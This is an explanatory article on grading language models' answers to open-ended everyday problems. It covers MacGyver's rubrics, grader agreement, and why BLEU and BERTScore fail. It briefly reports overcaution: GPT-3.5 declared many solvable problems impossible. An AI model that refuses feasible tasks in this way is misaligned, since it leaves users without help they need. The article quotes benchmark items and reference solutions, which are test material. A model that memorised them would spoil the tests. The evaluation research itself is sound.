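# How people grade language models' solutions to open-ended problems: feasibility, efficiency and wrong justifications

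## What are people asked to judge when a model solves an open-ended problem?

An open-ended problem, such as planning a repair with whatever is in the garage or proving a theorem in prose, has many acceptable solutions. When language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, solve these problems, researchers can't grade the solutions against a single reference answer, so they often hire people to judge them. Each of these graders (many papers call them "annotators") works from a rubric, which contains written criteria, answer options and examples.

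For example, a cook might need to roll out dough evenly without a rolling pin. The cook has a full bottle of wine, a silicone spatula, a clean cotton hand towel, a two-litre water jug and a wooden cutting board. The neat solution is to roll the dough with the bottle, but the cook could also roll it with the jug, if the jug is round and full, or lay the towel over the dough and lean on the cutting board. One model might answer in a single sentence about the bottle, and another in six steps that begin with wrapping the bottle in the towel. Any of these could flatten the dough, but they differ in how much work they take and how even the result is likely to be. A grader has to weigh those differences without an official answer to consult.

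### The MacGyver problems

*MacGyver* (Tian, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) collects 1,683 everyday problems of this sort, including the dough problem. The problems are meant to counter functional fixedness, the habit of seeing an object only in its usual role (a wine bottle is for wine). The models tested are long out of date, but the grading method has held up much better. The paper prints the grading forms in full, so readers can see exactly what the graders saw.

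GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, wrote the problems in three rounds. It wrote a plain version first, then gave an object a property that blocks an easy solution. In a problem about building a snowman without gloves, for instance, the thick wool socks that would make good mittens are damp. In the third round, it added objects that are probably useless. The extra rounds made the problems harder. On 200 problems that Tian and colleagues followed through all three rounds, the share of GPT-4's own answers that graders called feasible and efficient fell from 39.1% to 25.4%.

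Three people then checked each problem. They judged 1,306 solvable and 377 unsolvable, and Tian and colleagues discarded about 7% more as ambiguous or contradictory. Of the solvable problems, 1,073 require using at least one object in a way it wasn't designed for.

Each problem also comes with a reference solution, which is one answer known to be acceptable. For an unsolvable problem, this is an explanation of why nobody can reach the goal. GPT-4 drafted these too, and a draft went into the dataset only if all three human checkers accepted it. Otherwise, a person wrote a replacement. An answer that differs from the reference solution may still be acceptable. For example, if the reference solution rolls the dough with a bottle, the cutting board might have worked as well.

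### Two grading forms

Tian and colleagues used one form to check the whole dataset and GPT-4's answers to it, and another to compare several models with human solvers. The first form is more careful.

On the checking form, the grader first reads the problem without seeing an answer and decides whether it is solvable. The instructions count a problem as solvable only if someone could reach the goal in a safe and reasonable way using just the listed tools. Their example of an unsolvable problem is reheating takeaway food at a food truck park with a car engine, thin foil, a rock, a can of soda and a cloth bag. The engine is the only source of heat, and the instructions rule out cooking on it as unsafe. Some drivers do warm food on their engines, so even this example is a matter of judgement. A grader who finds the problem too vague to decide can mark it as ambiguous.

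What comes next depends on that first decision. A grader who called the problem solvable says whether an efficient solution needs unconventional use of a tool, then reads the model's answer and picks one of four labels:

- feasible and efficient;
- feasible but inefficient;
- infeasible, for example because one step cannot be done or uses a tool that is not on the list;
- wrong, because the model says that the goal is out of reach.

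A grader who judges the problem unsolvable then labels the model's answer as correct for the right reason, correct for the wrong reason, or wrong because it proposes a solution. Graders can revise their judgment of solvability after reading the answer, which seems sensible, since a good answer is sometimes the first sign that a solution exists. They can also earn a bonus of 50 cents for explaining why a problem is unsolvable and 20 cents for identifying the part of an answer that uses a tool unconventionally.

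The form has graders judge three qualities separately. An answer is feasible if its approach solves the stated problem and every step can be carried out with what is available. It is efficient if it has no needless steps and there is unlikely to be a solution that takes fewer steps or less labour. It is right for the wrong reason if its conclusion is correct but the justification given is false or does not support the conclusion. Each quality is hard to judge in some cases, and graders always decide by reading the answer and imagining it carried out, without trying it themselves.

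The comparison form is shorter. The grader reads the problem and the answer together, decides whether the answer is correct, chooses one of six categories and briefly defends the choice. Three of the categories count as correct:

- **A**: a feasible and efficient solution to a solvable problem;
- **B**: a feasible but less efficient solution;
- **C**: an unsolvable problem correctly identified, with the right justification.

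The other three count as wrong:

- **D**: a partly wrong answer, in which, say, one or two steps are infeasible;
- **E**: a mostly or entirely wrong answer;
- **F**: a failure to identify whether the problem is solvable.

This form distinguishes a plan with one bad step from a plan that is hopeless throughout, whereas both count as infeasible on the checking form. However, category F covers two opposite mistakes, giving up on a problem that has a solution and "solving" one that has none. There is also no category for an answer that correctly calls a problem unsolvable but gives a false reason. Graders have to put such an answer in another category, most likely D or E, where it can't be counted separately from the faulty plans.

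### The graders and how far they agreed

Tian and colleagues recruited their graders on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They used qualification tasks to select 160 workers and paid them more than 18 dollars an hour. Three workers graded each answer. The majority label usually became the gold label, or final verdict, but when graders split over efficiency, the harsher label did. The public release of the data, *MacGyver* (Tian, Ravichander and colleagues, 2024), contains about 4,700 answers with their human grades.

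Three graders are only worth having if they see roughly the same thing. The simplest test is to count how often they give an answer the same label, but that count flatters them, since two people who never read the answers would still match now and then by luck. The usual correction is a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is the proportion of agreement that remains after chance agreement is removed (Moons and Vandervieren, 2025, *Measuring agreement among several raters*). It equals the agreement graders achieved beyond chance, divided by the most they could have achieved beyond chance. It is 1 when graders always agree, 0 when they do no better than chance, and negative when they do worse.

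Suppose two graders sort 100 answers into "feasible" and "infeasible". *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide for medical researchers, suggests finding the chance level by imagining that each grader tosses a fair coin for every answer. Both coins would come up "feasible" a quarter of the time (0.5 × 0.5) and "infeasible" another quarter, so the graders would agree on half the answers by chance. If the real graders agree on 85 of the 100, kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.70, which means their agreement is 70% of the way from chance to perfect. In practice, the chance level depends on how often each grader uses each label. The coin example assumes that both use the two labels equally often.

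For MacGyver, Tian and colleagues report a kappa of 0.67 on whether a problem is solvable, 0.77 on whether it needs unconventional tool use, and 0.71 on the grading of answers. A kappa of 0.71 means, roughly, that two graders gave the same label to 76% of answers. This estimate is rough because it assumes that graders spread their labels evenly over the six categories of the comparison form, which would make chance agreement one in six, and they did not. Cohen's kappa is defined for two graders, and MacGyver had three. Tian and colleagues describe their figures as averages, presumably over pairs of graders; Moons and Vandervieren point to the related Fleiss' kappa for larger groups.

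All three figures fall between 0.61 and 0.80, which counts as "substantial" agreement on a scale by Landis and Koch that researchers often consult. *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a study of how consistently observers classify broken shoulders, applies the same scale and notes that its boundaries are arbitrary. The order of the three figures is more informative than the label. Graders agreed least on whether a problem can be solved, and everything else on the checking form depends on that question. Two graders who disagree on it see different options when they judge the answer.

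### What one accuracy figure hides

Tian and colleagues used the comparison form on a representative sample of 323 problems, which they gave to seven models and 252 people in Britain. They recruited these people through a different website from the American graders so that nobody would grade their own work. No one attempted every problem, so the human row below uses one randomly chosen human answer per problem. The figures are percentages of all answers, for five of the models. They date from 2023 and don't measure what current models can do.

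| Solver | Total correct (A + B + C) | A: efficient | B: less efficient | C: unsolvable, rightly explained | D: partly wrong | E: mostly wrong | F: solvability missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b | 35.5 | 8.9 | 18.1 | 8.5 | 6.9 | 27.0 | 30.6 |
| PaLM2 | 40.6 | 14.7 | 25.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 | 35.5 | 13.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 40.6 | 13.8 | 15.4 | 11.4 | 10.2 | 11.4 | 37.8 |
| Claude2 | 52.7 | 14.0 | 22.2 | 16.5 | 8.2 | 12.3 | 26.7 |
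| GPT-4 | 62.4 | 24.8 | 35.5 | 2.1 | 11.9 | 14.9 | 10.8 |
| Human | 65.1 | 27.6 | 27.6 | 9.9 | 5.6 | 10.8 | 18.6 |

Overall, a random human answer beats GPT-4 by 65.1% to 62.4%, but that gap is too small to mean much because, with 323 problems, each total has a sampling error of about five points either way. The difference is clearer on unsolvable problems. Correctly explained unsolvable problems made up 9.9% of the human answers and 2.1% of GPT-4's, or about 32 answers against 7, and sampling error is unlikely to explain that difference. If the sample contained the same share of unsolvable problems as the full dataset (22.4%), people correctly explained a little under half of them and GPT-4 about one in ten.

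On the solvable problems alone, GPT-4 is nominally ahead. Categories A and B together come to 60.3% for GPT-4 and 55.2% for the human answers, though this gap is also within sampling error. The headline result therefore depends on how many impossible problems the researchers chose to include, which the totals don't show.

Tian and colleagues also collected several answers per problem from GPT-4 and from people. Averaged over these answers, the share in category C rises to 5.0% for GPT-4 and 12.9% for people. The figures clearly depend on which answers are sampled, but people's share remains well above GPT-4's.

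PaLM2 and GPT-3.5 show this more clearly, because both scored 40.6% but failed in opposite ways. PaLM2, a Google model, produced plans whether or not a plan was possible. It did not correctly explain any of the unsolvable problems, and graders found more than a third of its answers mostly or entirely wrong. GPT-3.5 too often declared problems impossible. Its 37.8% in category F is larger than the whole share of unsolvable problems, so much of it must come from solvable ones. On the same assumption about the sample, GPT-3.5 declared at least a third of the solvable problems impossible. A user with a leaking pipe might get an unworkable plan from PaLM2 and be told by GPT-3.5 that nothing can be done.

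The table also suggests that categories E and F on the form overlap, so the distinction between them is not fully reliable. PaLM2 got every unsolvable problem wrong, so one would expect roughly 22% of its answers to be in F, but graders put only 13.1% there. Most of the missing answers probably went into E, which is understandable because a plan for doing the impossible is also an entirely wrong answer.

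*Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (Tan, Choy and colleagues, 2026) divides the qualities differently. It uses a model judge, a language model prompted to grade another model's answers, to score answers to 300 of the MacGyver problems for feasibility, safety and effectiveness. Safety gets its own score, whereas the checking form had made it part of what "solvable" means. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, received 0.82 for feasibility, 0.86 for safety and 0.21 for effectiveness. Its overall score of 0.63 is the average of the three and is not close to any of them.

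*CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) used a model to rate answers to 100 MacGyver tasks from 1 to 5 on six criteria: correctness, feasibility, physical grounding, coverage of the constraints, tool usage and creativity. With a plain prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini averaged 4.22 for tool usage and 3.44 for feasibility, so it was better at keeping to the listed tools than at doing something workable with them. The criteria don't include efficiency or the ability to recognise an impossible task.

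## Why do text-matching metrics fail on such answers?

Text-matching metrics do very badly on open-ended problems, and adding more reference solutions would fix only part of the problem. With these metrics, a program compares each answer with a reference solution, which every MacGyver problem already has. This avoids paying three people to read every answer, which is slow and expensive. Researchers have scored machine translation this way for more than twenty years, and many of them use the same metrics on other kinds of text.

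### Three ways to compare two texts

The simplest metric, exact match, gives an answer 1 if it is identical to the reference, usually ignoring capitalization and extra spaces, and 0 otherwise. This works for questions with a short, fixed answer such as "42". But two people describing the same plan almost never use the same words in the same order, so nearly every answer to an open-ended problem would get 0.

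BLEU gives partial credit for overlapping words. The version that looks at single words and pairs of words, BLEU-2, has this formula:

BLEU-2 = BP × √(p₁ × p₂)

Here p₁ is the proportion of the answer's words that also appear in the reference, and p₂ is the same proportion for pairs of neighbouring words. Each word in the reference counts only once, so repeating "the" doesn't raise the score. BP is a brevity penalty, which stops a two-word answer from scoring well because both words match. It equals 1 if the answer is at least as long as the reference and e^(1 − r/c) if it is shorter, where r is the reference's length and c is the answer's. BLEU-3 adds the proportion for runs of three words and takes a cube root instead of a square root.

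An obvious weakness is that BLEU gives no credit for synonyms. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, give the example of the reference "people like foreign cars". BLEU prefers "people like visiting places abroad" to "consumers prefer imported cars", although only the second means the same thing. Their own metric, also called BERTScore, compares meanings in four steps:

1. A language model turns each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that depends on the word and its neighbours. Words with similar uses get similar lists.
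2. The program measures how similar two words are by the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction.
3. It matches each word of the reference with the most similar word in the answer and averages the similarities. This average is the recall, R. Matching in the other direction, from answer to reference, gives the precision, P.
4. The final score is 2PR / (P + R).

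In practice, the scores fall in a narrow band, so Zhang and colleagues offer a rescaled version in which two randomly paired sentences score 0 on average. Rescaling makes the scores easier to read but doesn't change the ranking of answers.

### A candle on the wall

The instructions to MacGyver's graders use a classic puzzle as an example. A candle, a sturdy paper box without a top, some thumbtacks and a box of matches are on a desk against a wall. The task is to put the candle on the wall so that no wax drips onto the desk. The efficient solution is to pin the paper box to the wall and put the candle in it.

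Suppose the reference reads "Pin the box to the wall with thumbtacks and stand the candle in it". It has 14 words and therefore 13 pairs of neighbouring words. Here is how BLEU-2 scores two possible answers:

| Answer | Would it work? | Words matched | Pairs matched | BLEU-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pin the candle to the wall with thumbtacks and stand the box in it | No | 14 of 14 | 11 of 13 | 0.92 |
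| Tack up the carton as a shelf then melt wax to fix the taper on top | Yes | 3 of 16 | 0 of 15 | 0 |

The first answer only swaps "box" and "candle". Two of its 13 word pairs, "candle to" and "box in", are not in the reference, so it scores √(1 × 11/13), or about 0.92, even though its plan is impossible because a box can't stand in a candle. The second answer describes a sound plan but scores 0, because none of its word pairs match the reference and the formula multiplies by p₂. Some versions of BLEU use smoothing to avoid such zeros, which would give the second answer a small positive score but still rank it below the first.

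BERTScore should handle the second answer better, since "carton" is close in meaning to "box" and "taper" to "candle". The swapped answer is harder for it because every word also appears in the reference, so only the change in the words around it can lower the similarity.

Zhang and colleagues tested their metric, BERTScore, on word swaps of this kind, such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". The test mixes such pairs with real paraphrases and measures how often a metric scores a real paraphrase above a false one. BLEU scored 0.53 and BERTScore about 0.69, where chance is 0.5. BERTScore is clearly better but still gets the order wrong about three times in ten.

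### What MacGyver's graders thought

Tian and colleagues compared the metrics' scores with their human grades. The Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise together in a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship, was 0.07 for both BLEU-2 and BLEU-3 and 0.12 for BERTScore. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one score that a linear relationship with the other accounts for, so BERTScore accounts for about 1.4% of the variation in the grades and each BLEU metric for about 0.5%.

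These figures are weaker evidence than they appear. Tian and colleagues give them in one sentence among the paper's limitations, without saying how many answers they are based on or how grades were converted to numbers. They do say that the calculation assumes several references per problem, which matters because the most obvious defense of the metrics is that they had too few references.

### What more references would fix

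Having too few references causes some of the trouble. Adding the "carton" answer to the references would raise its score from 0 to 1. But the list would need to cover every good idea, and the cleverest ones are the most likely to be missing. For BLEU, it would also need to cover most ways of wording each idea. BERTScore reduces the wording problem, but an answer that rolls the dough with a water jug still differs from a reference that uses a wine bottle and a cutting board.

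In an experiment by Tan and colleagues, variety in wording was only a rough guide to variety in ideas. For 50 MacGyver problems, three people compared models in pairs and chose the one with the greater breadth of ideas. Word-based measures of variety agreed with the people only modestly (Cohen's kappa of 0.34 to 0.37). Embedding similarity reached 0.49, and a measure that first groups proposed steps by meaning reached 0.56. These measures assess variety, not correctness, but a list of reference answers has to cover the same variety.

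Adding more references doesn't help these metrics catch small changes of wording that reverse the physical meaning. GPT-4 made a mistake of this kind on MacGyver when it put a shoe box inside an empty DVD case, which would be fine the other way round. BLEU counts a match with any reference, and BERTScore compares the answer with each reference and keeps the highest score, so a new reference can raise the score of a bad plan but can hardly ever lower it. The swapped candle plan keeps its score of 0.92 however many good solutions are added.

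Adding a second reference can raise a bad answer's score. MacGyver's instructions also accept a clumsier solution to the candle problem, which uses melted wax to stick the candle to the wall and puts the box underneath. Suppose the second reference is "Stand the box on the desk and stick the candle to the wall with wax", and the answer is "Pin the candle to the wall with thumbtacks and stand the box on the desk". The instructions reject a plan much like this answer, partly because thumbtacks won't hold the candle firmly. With only the first reference, the answer matches 12 of its 15 words and 10 of its 14 pairs, and BLEU-2 is about 0.76. With both references, every word and every pair appears in at least one of them, so the score rises to 1, the maximum. BLEU doesn't measure whether the parts taken from the two accepted solutions work together.

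More fundamentally, neither formula accounts for what would happen if someone carried out the plan. The only inputs are the answer and the reference, so the same pair would get the same score even if the problem said the box on the desk was soaking wet. Even if a researcher wrote a new reference to account for the wet box, an answer that ignored it could still share most of its words with that reference, because both would be about pinning, candles and walls. MacGyver has many such details, like the damp socks in the snowman problem.

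Programs can check the consequences of an answer when someone has written down the rules. In formal planning problems, each action has stated conditions and effects, so a program can simulate a plan to see whether it runs. *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (2025) does this with a validator called VAL and reports the proportion of plans that are fully executable. This is much closer to a test of feasibility than any comparison of texts, but problems involving objects like wax, cardboard and thumbtacks don't come with such rules.

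Text-matching metrics can also miss false justifications, because a false explanation of why a problem is unsolvable can look almost the same as the true one in the reference. In the earlier example of takeaway food that nobody can safely reheat on a car engine, the reference might be "The food cannot be reheated because the engine is not safe to cook on". An answer that replaces "engine" with "foil" keeps the correct conclusion but gives a false reason, and it still scores about 0.89. Zhang and colleagues similarly point out that BLEU only mildly penalises an answer for swapping cause and effect ("A because B" for "B because A"). Extra references would again give the false explanation more text to resemble.

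Adding more reference answers helps when valid answers score too low, but not when invalid answers score too high, which is the more dangerous error for anyone who plans to follow a model's advice.

### Do newer metrics do better?

Later studies mostly confirm that text overlap is a weak guide to quality, though the strength of the relationship varies widely. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review of this research, finds that studies comparing metrics with human judgement often report no correlation or inconsistent results.

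*EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) provides an example with much stronger models than MacGyver's. Experts graded six models' answers to open-ended business questions, such as how to handle a difficult decision in a particular European market. Thirty-two of the questions also had reference answers written by experts. BLEU's average correlation with the experts' scores was 0.27. ROUGE, a similar metric from research on summaries, reached 0.37.

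That is better than on MacGyver but still too weak for grading. BLEU gave GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 identical average scores, and so did ROUGE, while the experts gave them 3.78, 3.57 and 3.30 out of 5. The metrics did identify the weakest model, Mistral Large.

Learned metrics, which researchers train to imitate human ratings, can also be unreliable. Most of the evidence on them comes from translation, which should suit them because the original sentence limits what a good answer can say. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) tested several metrics on translations of Galen, the ancient Greek physician. The learned metric BLEURT had a correlation of only 0.32 with human scores, compared with 0.75 for BERTScore. COMET, another learned metric, did better than BLEURT but masked some catastrophic failures. BLEU gave scores between 9% and 18% to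 three translations that people scored between 95 and 98 out of 100, so there is little reason to trust it to grade a plan.

*JUDGEBERT* (2025) compares BERTScore with human ratings of how well a simplified legal sentence keeps the meaning of the original. BERTScore's rating was higher than the human one in 82% of cases. This may be partly because raw BERTScores are generally high, but anyone who used a cut-off score to accept simplifications would accept too many bad ones.

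Evidence on plans is scarcer. *A Persian Vision-Language-Action Dataset and Benchmark* (Pourasghari, Sadidpour and Roustaei, 2026) introduces a metric for step-by-step plans that a robot might follow in a home or office. The metric compares steps by meaning and deducts points for extra steps and steps in the wrong order. In a blind study of 79 model outputs, it tracked human judgement at least as closely as a model judge did. However, the score depends on resemblance to a reference plan, so a clever plan that used different steps would presumably score badly.

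Researchers still score plans by their wording. *AssetOpsBench* (2025), a test of AI agents for industrial maintenance, combines BERTScore and ROUGE into a single planning score. *X-Planner* (2026) reports BERTScores for short robot plans but warns that they are not task success rates. Its own model scored 0.901, and the three rivals it mentions all scored within 0.02 of that. It is unclear what a difference that small means for how well a robot performs its tasks.

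Another approach keeps the reference but drops the word matching. In *StepBench* (2026), a model judge uses the reference steps to check for critical failures, with instructions to accept different wording, a different order and harmless additions. This is a form of grading, and it raises the separate question of how far to trust the judge.

### Where matching works

Text matching does work on some long answers. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) collected solutions to German law exam cases, and three people graded each of 45 solutions without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. BLEU's correlation with the average human grade was 0.70, ten times the MacGyver figure. BERTScore's correlation was 0.59, but on only 15 solutions.

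The correlation probably comes from how German law students write. Good answers name a legal rule, define its terms, apply them to the facts and state the result, and they cite the same statutes, so much of their overlap with the reference is in substance. The graders also used a rubric based on the reference solution, as Nagl and colleagues point out, so some correlation was to be expected. Longer answers tended to do well on both measures too, and controlling for length weakened the correlation without removing it.

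BLEU agrees less with a model judge when answers don't follow a template. Nagl and colleagues also set short questions on legal principles, which don't call for the full exam structure. BLEU's correlation with the judge's scores was 0.13 on those questions, compared with 0.58 for the models' answers to the exam cases. A plan for mounting a candle has even less of a template than these short answers.

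Metrics can also be more useful for ranking systems than for grading single answers, because some of the errors cancel out over many answers. In the translation data that Zhang and colleagues used, BLEU's correlation with human scores was 0.97 for whole German-to-English systems. For individual sentences it was 0.42, by a different correlation measure. But averaging doesn't remove errors that consistently favor one system. A model that habitually wrote infeasible plans in the reference's vocabulary would keep its unfair advantage even over a thousand problems. On the *EuroExec* questions, averaging didn't recover the experts' ranking.

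Text matching works best when only a short final answer matters, but even then a crude comparison can fail because of the answer's format. *BALSAM* (2025), a set of tests for Arabic language models, found that BLEU and ROUGE gave a model with terse answers higher scores than wordier models. When a language model first extracted the answer from the surrounding text, BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore generally correlated better with human judgement.

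In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) present IMO-AnswerBench, a set of 400 problems from mathematical olympiads, each with a short answer. A program that compares strings would reject "all real numbers except -4" if the answer key was "(−∞, −4) ∪ (−4, ∞)", although the two are the same set. So their checker, AnswerAutoGrader, prompts Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to find the final answer in each solution and check whether it is equivalent to the key.

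The checker's verdicts matched those of human experts on 791 of 800 solutions, or about 99%. It rejected eight correct answers and accepted one wrong answer. It is accurate enough at this job that paying people to do the checking would waste money.

The checker's job is easy partly because people had already chosen problems with short answers and reworded others so that each had a single clear result. Nobody can reword the candle problem that way without giving away the solution. Luong and colleagues describe the checker's purpose as mainly format matching. For their main results on written proofs, they relied on human experts, since a correct final answer can follow faulty reasoning.

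## How do graders decide whether a solution is feasible?

MacGyver's graders call a solution feasible only if its approach solves the stated problem and every step is achievable with the listed tools.

### One impossible step is enough

A solution is infeasible if even one of its steps is impossible to carry out, however good the others are, so longer solutions are riskier. Suppose each step in a model's plans has a 95% chance of being achievable, independently of the others. A one-step plan passes 95% of the time, a six-step plan 74% of the time (0.95⁶) and a ten-step plan 60% of the time. Real steps aren't independent, since a model that misunderstands an object will probably misuse it more than once, but each extra step still adds a chance of failure.

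This strictness makes sense when the rest of the plan depends on the impossible step, but less sense when the step is optional. For example, an answer to the dough problem might tell the cook to roll the dough with the wine bottle and then measure its thickness with a ruler, which isn't on the list. The cook could skip the measuring and still have flat dough, but the answer is infeasible under a literal reading of the definition. Some graders would probably let it pass, and the instructions don't specify whether they should.

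A plan can also be infeasible even when every step is easy. GPT-4 once suggested saving space in a suitcase by cutting a comforter into smaller pieces with scissors, which is easy to do but would ruin the comforter.

### Three ways to mount a candle

Tian and colleagues' instructions to graders include three solutions to the candle problem. Two count as feasible, pinning up the box and sticking the candle to the wall with wax, although the wax solution is inefficient. The infeasible one is to attach the candle directly to the wall with thumbtacks and put the box on the desk underneath, with its base facing the user.

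This last plan has two faults. Thumbtacks won't hold the candle tightly, so one step can't be carried out. The box can be placed on its side, but then it can't hold the dripping wax, which defeats the purpose. Correcting only one fault would leave the solution infeasible.

The example also shows how much graders rely on intuition. The objection in the instructions is that it is "not straightforward" how to attach the candle with tacks, but that doesn't show it is impossible. Long tacks might hold a very thin candle. Melted wax might not hold a heavy candle on a smooth painted wall, yet that step is accepted without comment. Both verdicts are probably right for an ordinary candle, but a grader who has never tried either method can't be sure.

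### Where safety comes in

In MacGyver, graders consider safety only when they first decide whether the problem is solvable. It is not part of the definition of a feasible solution. In the food truck problem, a grader who follows the instructions would therefore mark an answer that uses the car engine as wrong because it "solves" an unsolvable problem, not because its steps are infeasible.

This works when the only way to reach the goal is dangerous, but it doesn't cover cases where a safe way exists and the model chooses a dangerous one. If the list of tools also included a microwave, the problem would be solvable, and an answer that used the engine instead would still consist of achievable steps that warm the food. The definition of feasibility gives no grounds for rejecting that answer, so graders would have to decide for themselves whether the safety requirement also applies to it.

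Some problems avoid this gap because they include a constraint that rules out the danger. In one, the user wants to heat leftover pizza in a hotel room with tools that include an iron. The constraint is that the iron should not touch the pizza directly, so a grader can reject an answer that breaks this rule without assessing the risk.

The candle problem has no such constraint, and its recommended solution puts a lit candle in a paper box. The instructions call this efficient and don't mention fire. A cautious grader who had just read that cooking on an engine is unsafe could reasonably reject this solution.

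### What was wrong with GPT-4's answers

In 2023, GPT-4 answered the 1,306 solvable problems, and graders found 37.5% of its answers (about 490) infeasible. On the 200 problems that Tian and colleagues followed through three rounds of writing, the infeasible share rose from 24.0% to 35.7%.

Tian and colleagues then read 200 answers that graders had marked infeasible and sorted the errors into five categories. An answer could contain several errors. The last column of this table is an interpretation of what each category requires of a grader.

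| Error | Share of errors | How a grader can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Using a tool in a way that doesn't work | 42.4% | Know how the object behaves |
| Missing the goal | 17.7% | Picture the result and compare it with the goal |
| Using an unavailable tool | 16.9% | Check the list of tools |
| Misunderstanding space | 10.8% | Picture the objects' sizes and positions |
| Ignoring a constraint | 9.5% | Reread the problem |

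Unavailable tools and ignored constraints make up 26.4% of the errors, and a careful reader can find most of these by comparing the answer with the problem. The other three categories make up 70.9%, and they require the grader to picture what would happen if someone tried the solution. This is easy for an answer that used a stapler to fasten duct tape to broken glasses. Another answer proposed lifting an egg yolk with chopsticks, which Tian and colleagues treat as a mistake, but a grader who is good with chopsticks might disagree.

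These figures cover only answers that graders had already rejected. If graders tend to overlook a certain kind of fault, the table will undercount it without showing by how much.

Checking each step seems to help. On 180 solvable problems, Tian and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to verify that every step of its answer was physically feasible and to revise the answer if necessary. The share of infeasible answers fell by 9.7 percentage points. The same prompt didn't reduce infeasible answers from Claude2 or Llama2-13b. Llama2 always labeled its original answer as mistaken and changed it blindly. A step-by-step check is useful only if the checker can tell what is physically possible, which presumably applies to human graders too.

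### Asking about feasibility, safety and effectiveness separately

Tan and colleagues wrote a different form for MacGyver problems, which they used to test their model judge against people. Five students read 50 answers from three models and gave each one a yes or no on three criteria:

- **Feasible**: an average person could carry out the solution with the materials.
- **Safe**: a normal person who carried it out would not suffer bodily harm.
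- **Effective**: the solution fully resolves the user's problem. A partial fix doesn't count.

MacGyver's definition of feasibility covers both whether people can carry out the steps and whether the steps solve the problem. Tan and colleagues separate these. Their instructions even say that an infeasible solution can count as effective, for instance if it would work without the limits on the available items. This is how three answers would probably fare under each set of definitions:

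| Answer | Feasible | Safe | Effective | MacGyver's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut up the comforter to save space | Yes | Yes | No | Infeasible |
| Roll the dough with a neighbour's rolling pin | No | Yes | Yes | Infeasible |
| Warm the takeaway food on the car engine | Yes | Debatable | Yes | Wrong, because the problem is unsolvable |

The separate verdicts are more useful to someone trying to improve a model. MacGyver's checking form gives the same label to the comforter answer, which comes from misunderstanding the goal, and the rolling pin answer, which comes from ignoring the list of tools.

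By majority vote, the students called 52% of the answers feasible (26 answers), 90% safe and 22% effective (11 answers). At least 15 of the 26 feasible answers therefore did not fully solve the problem. Reporting only the feasibility figure would make the models look much more useful than they were.

However, the instructions define feasibility by what an average person could do, while also telling graders to assume an ideal scenario in which a well-trained person who can take precautions carries out the task. It is hard to apply both standards to the chopsticks and the egg yolk. The ideal scenario also makes the safety test very lenient, possibly enough to accept the car engine, since a well-trained person can do many dangerous things without getting hurt.

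Tan and colleagues also told the students to expect roughly 50% of solutions to be feasible, 80–90% to be safe and 30–40% to be effective. The feasibility and safety results were very close to these estimates. The estimates may simply have been good, but a student who was unsure about an answer could have used them to decide, so the match is weak evidence that the verdicts are right.

Asking graders separate questions did not produce strong agreement either. Cohen's kappa between pairs of students ranged from 0.11 to 0.35, compared with an average of 0.71 for the grading of answers in the original MacGyver study. Part of the difference is statistical, because when nearly every answer is safe, graders often agree by chance and a few disagreements are enough to lower kappa. Even so, these students often disagreed about whether an answer met the criteria.

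### Checking the part as well as the object

Another approach is to settle the physical facts before anyone grades an answer. For *CreativityBench*, Qian and colleagues used GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, to build a database of about 3,800 household objects divided into 26,000 parts. For each part, the database lists properties such as shape and rigidity, possible uses, and the conditions for each use. For example, glass can cut materials softer than itself, but someone may have to break it first.

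Qian and colleagues then wrote the tasks backwards, again with GPT-5.2:

1. They chose a use from the database, often an unusual one. A key, for instance, can open a sealed box because its tip is rigid and sharp.
2. The model wrote a situation in which this use would solve the problem, without mentioning the use.
3. The model compared the chosen part with other parts of the same object and with other objects. It considered how accessible and safe each option was, whether people would be willing to use it, and how common that use was. Options that beat the intended solution led Qian and colleagues to drop the choice or leave the competing object out.
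4. They added between 3 and 12 other objects as distractions.

This produced about 14,000 tasks. The model being tested reads the situation and a description of every object, then names an object and a part and explains how to use them. A program can check the object and part against the intended solution, so only the explanation needs a judge. Qian and colleagues used another language model for that.

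The ten models tested chose the right object 51.5% of the time on average, but chose both the right object and the right part only 19.1% of the time. GPT-5.2 fell from 52.1% to 18.2%, and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, the best model on both measures, fell from 62.5% to 25.9%. Stronger models have come out since, so these figures may already be out of date, but they show how much a grader could miss by checking only that an answer uses a sensible object. For example, a grader could accept an answer that uses the key to open the box without noticing that it has the user push with the rounded end, which won't work.

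When a model chose the right object and part, the judge rated its explanation from 1 to 5 for feasibility and for physical grounding, meaning whether the explanation relied on the part's actual properties. The average was 3.59 for feasibility and 3.20 for physical grounding, so the models were better at proposing actions that sounded doable than at explaining why they would work.

A five-point scale also lets graders mark doubtful cases. In the rubric Qian and colleagues wrote for their earlier test on MacGyver problems, a feasibility score of 3 means the plan is possible in principle, but one or two steps are barely plausible. Their example is balancing a long beam on a narrow pivot. On MacGyver's checking form, a grader would have to call the same plan either feasible or infeasible.

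Each task has only one accepted answer, and a different object might also do the job, so 19.1% is not the share of answers that would work. When GPT-5.2 chose the wrong object, the judge gave its proposed action 4.30 out of 5 for feasibility, barely less than the 4.39 it gave when the object and part were both right. The score fell to 3.72 when GPT-5.2 chose the right object but the wrong part. This makes sense because another object can offer another solution, but the wrong part of an object, such as the wrong end of a key, usually can't replace the right one.

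In direct comparisons, the judge preferred the official solution to the models' wrong choices more than 95% of the time. But the judge had also read the arguments for the official solution, so the comparisons were not neutral.

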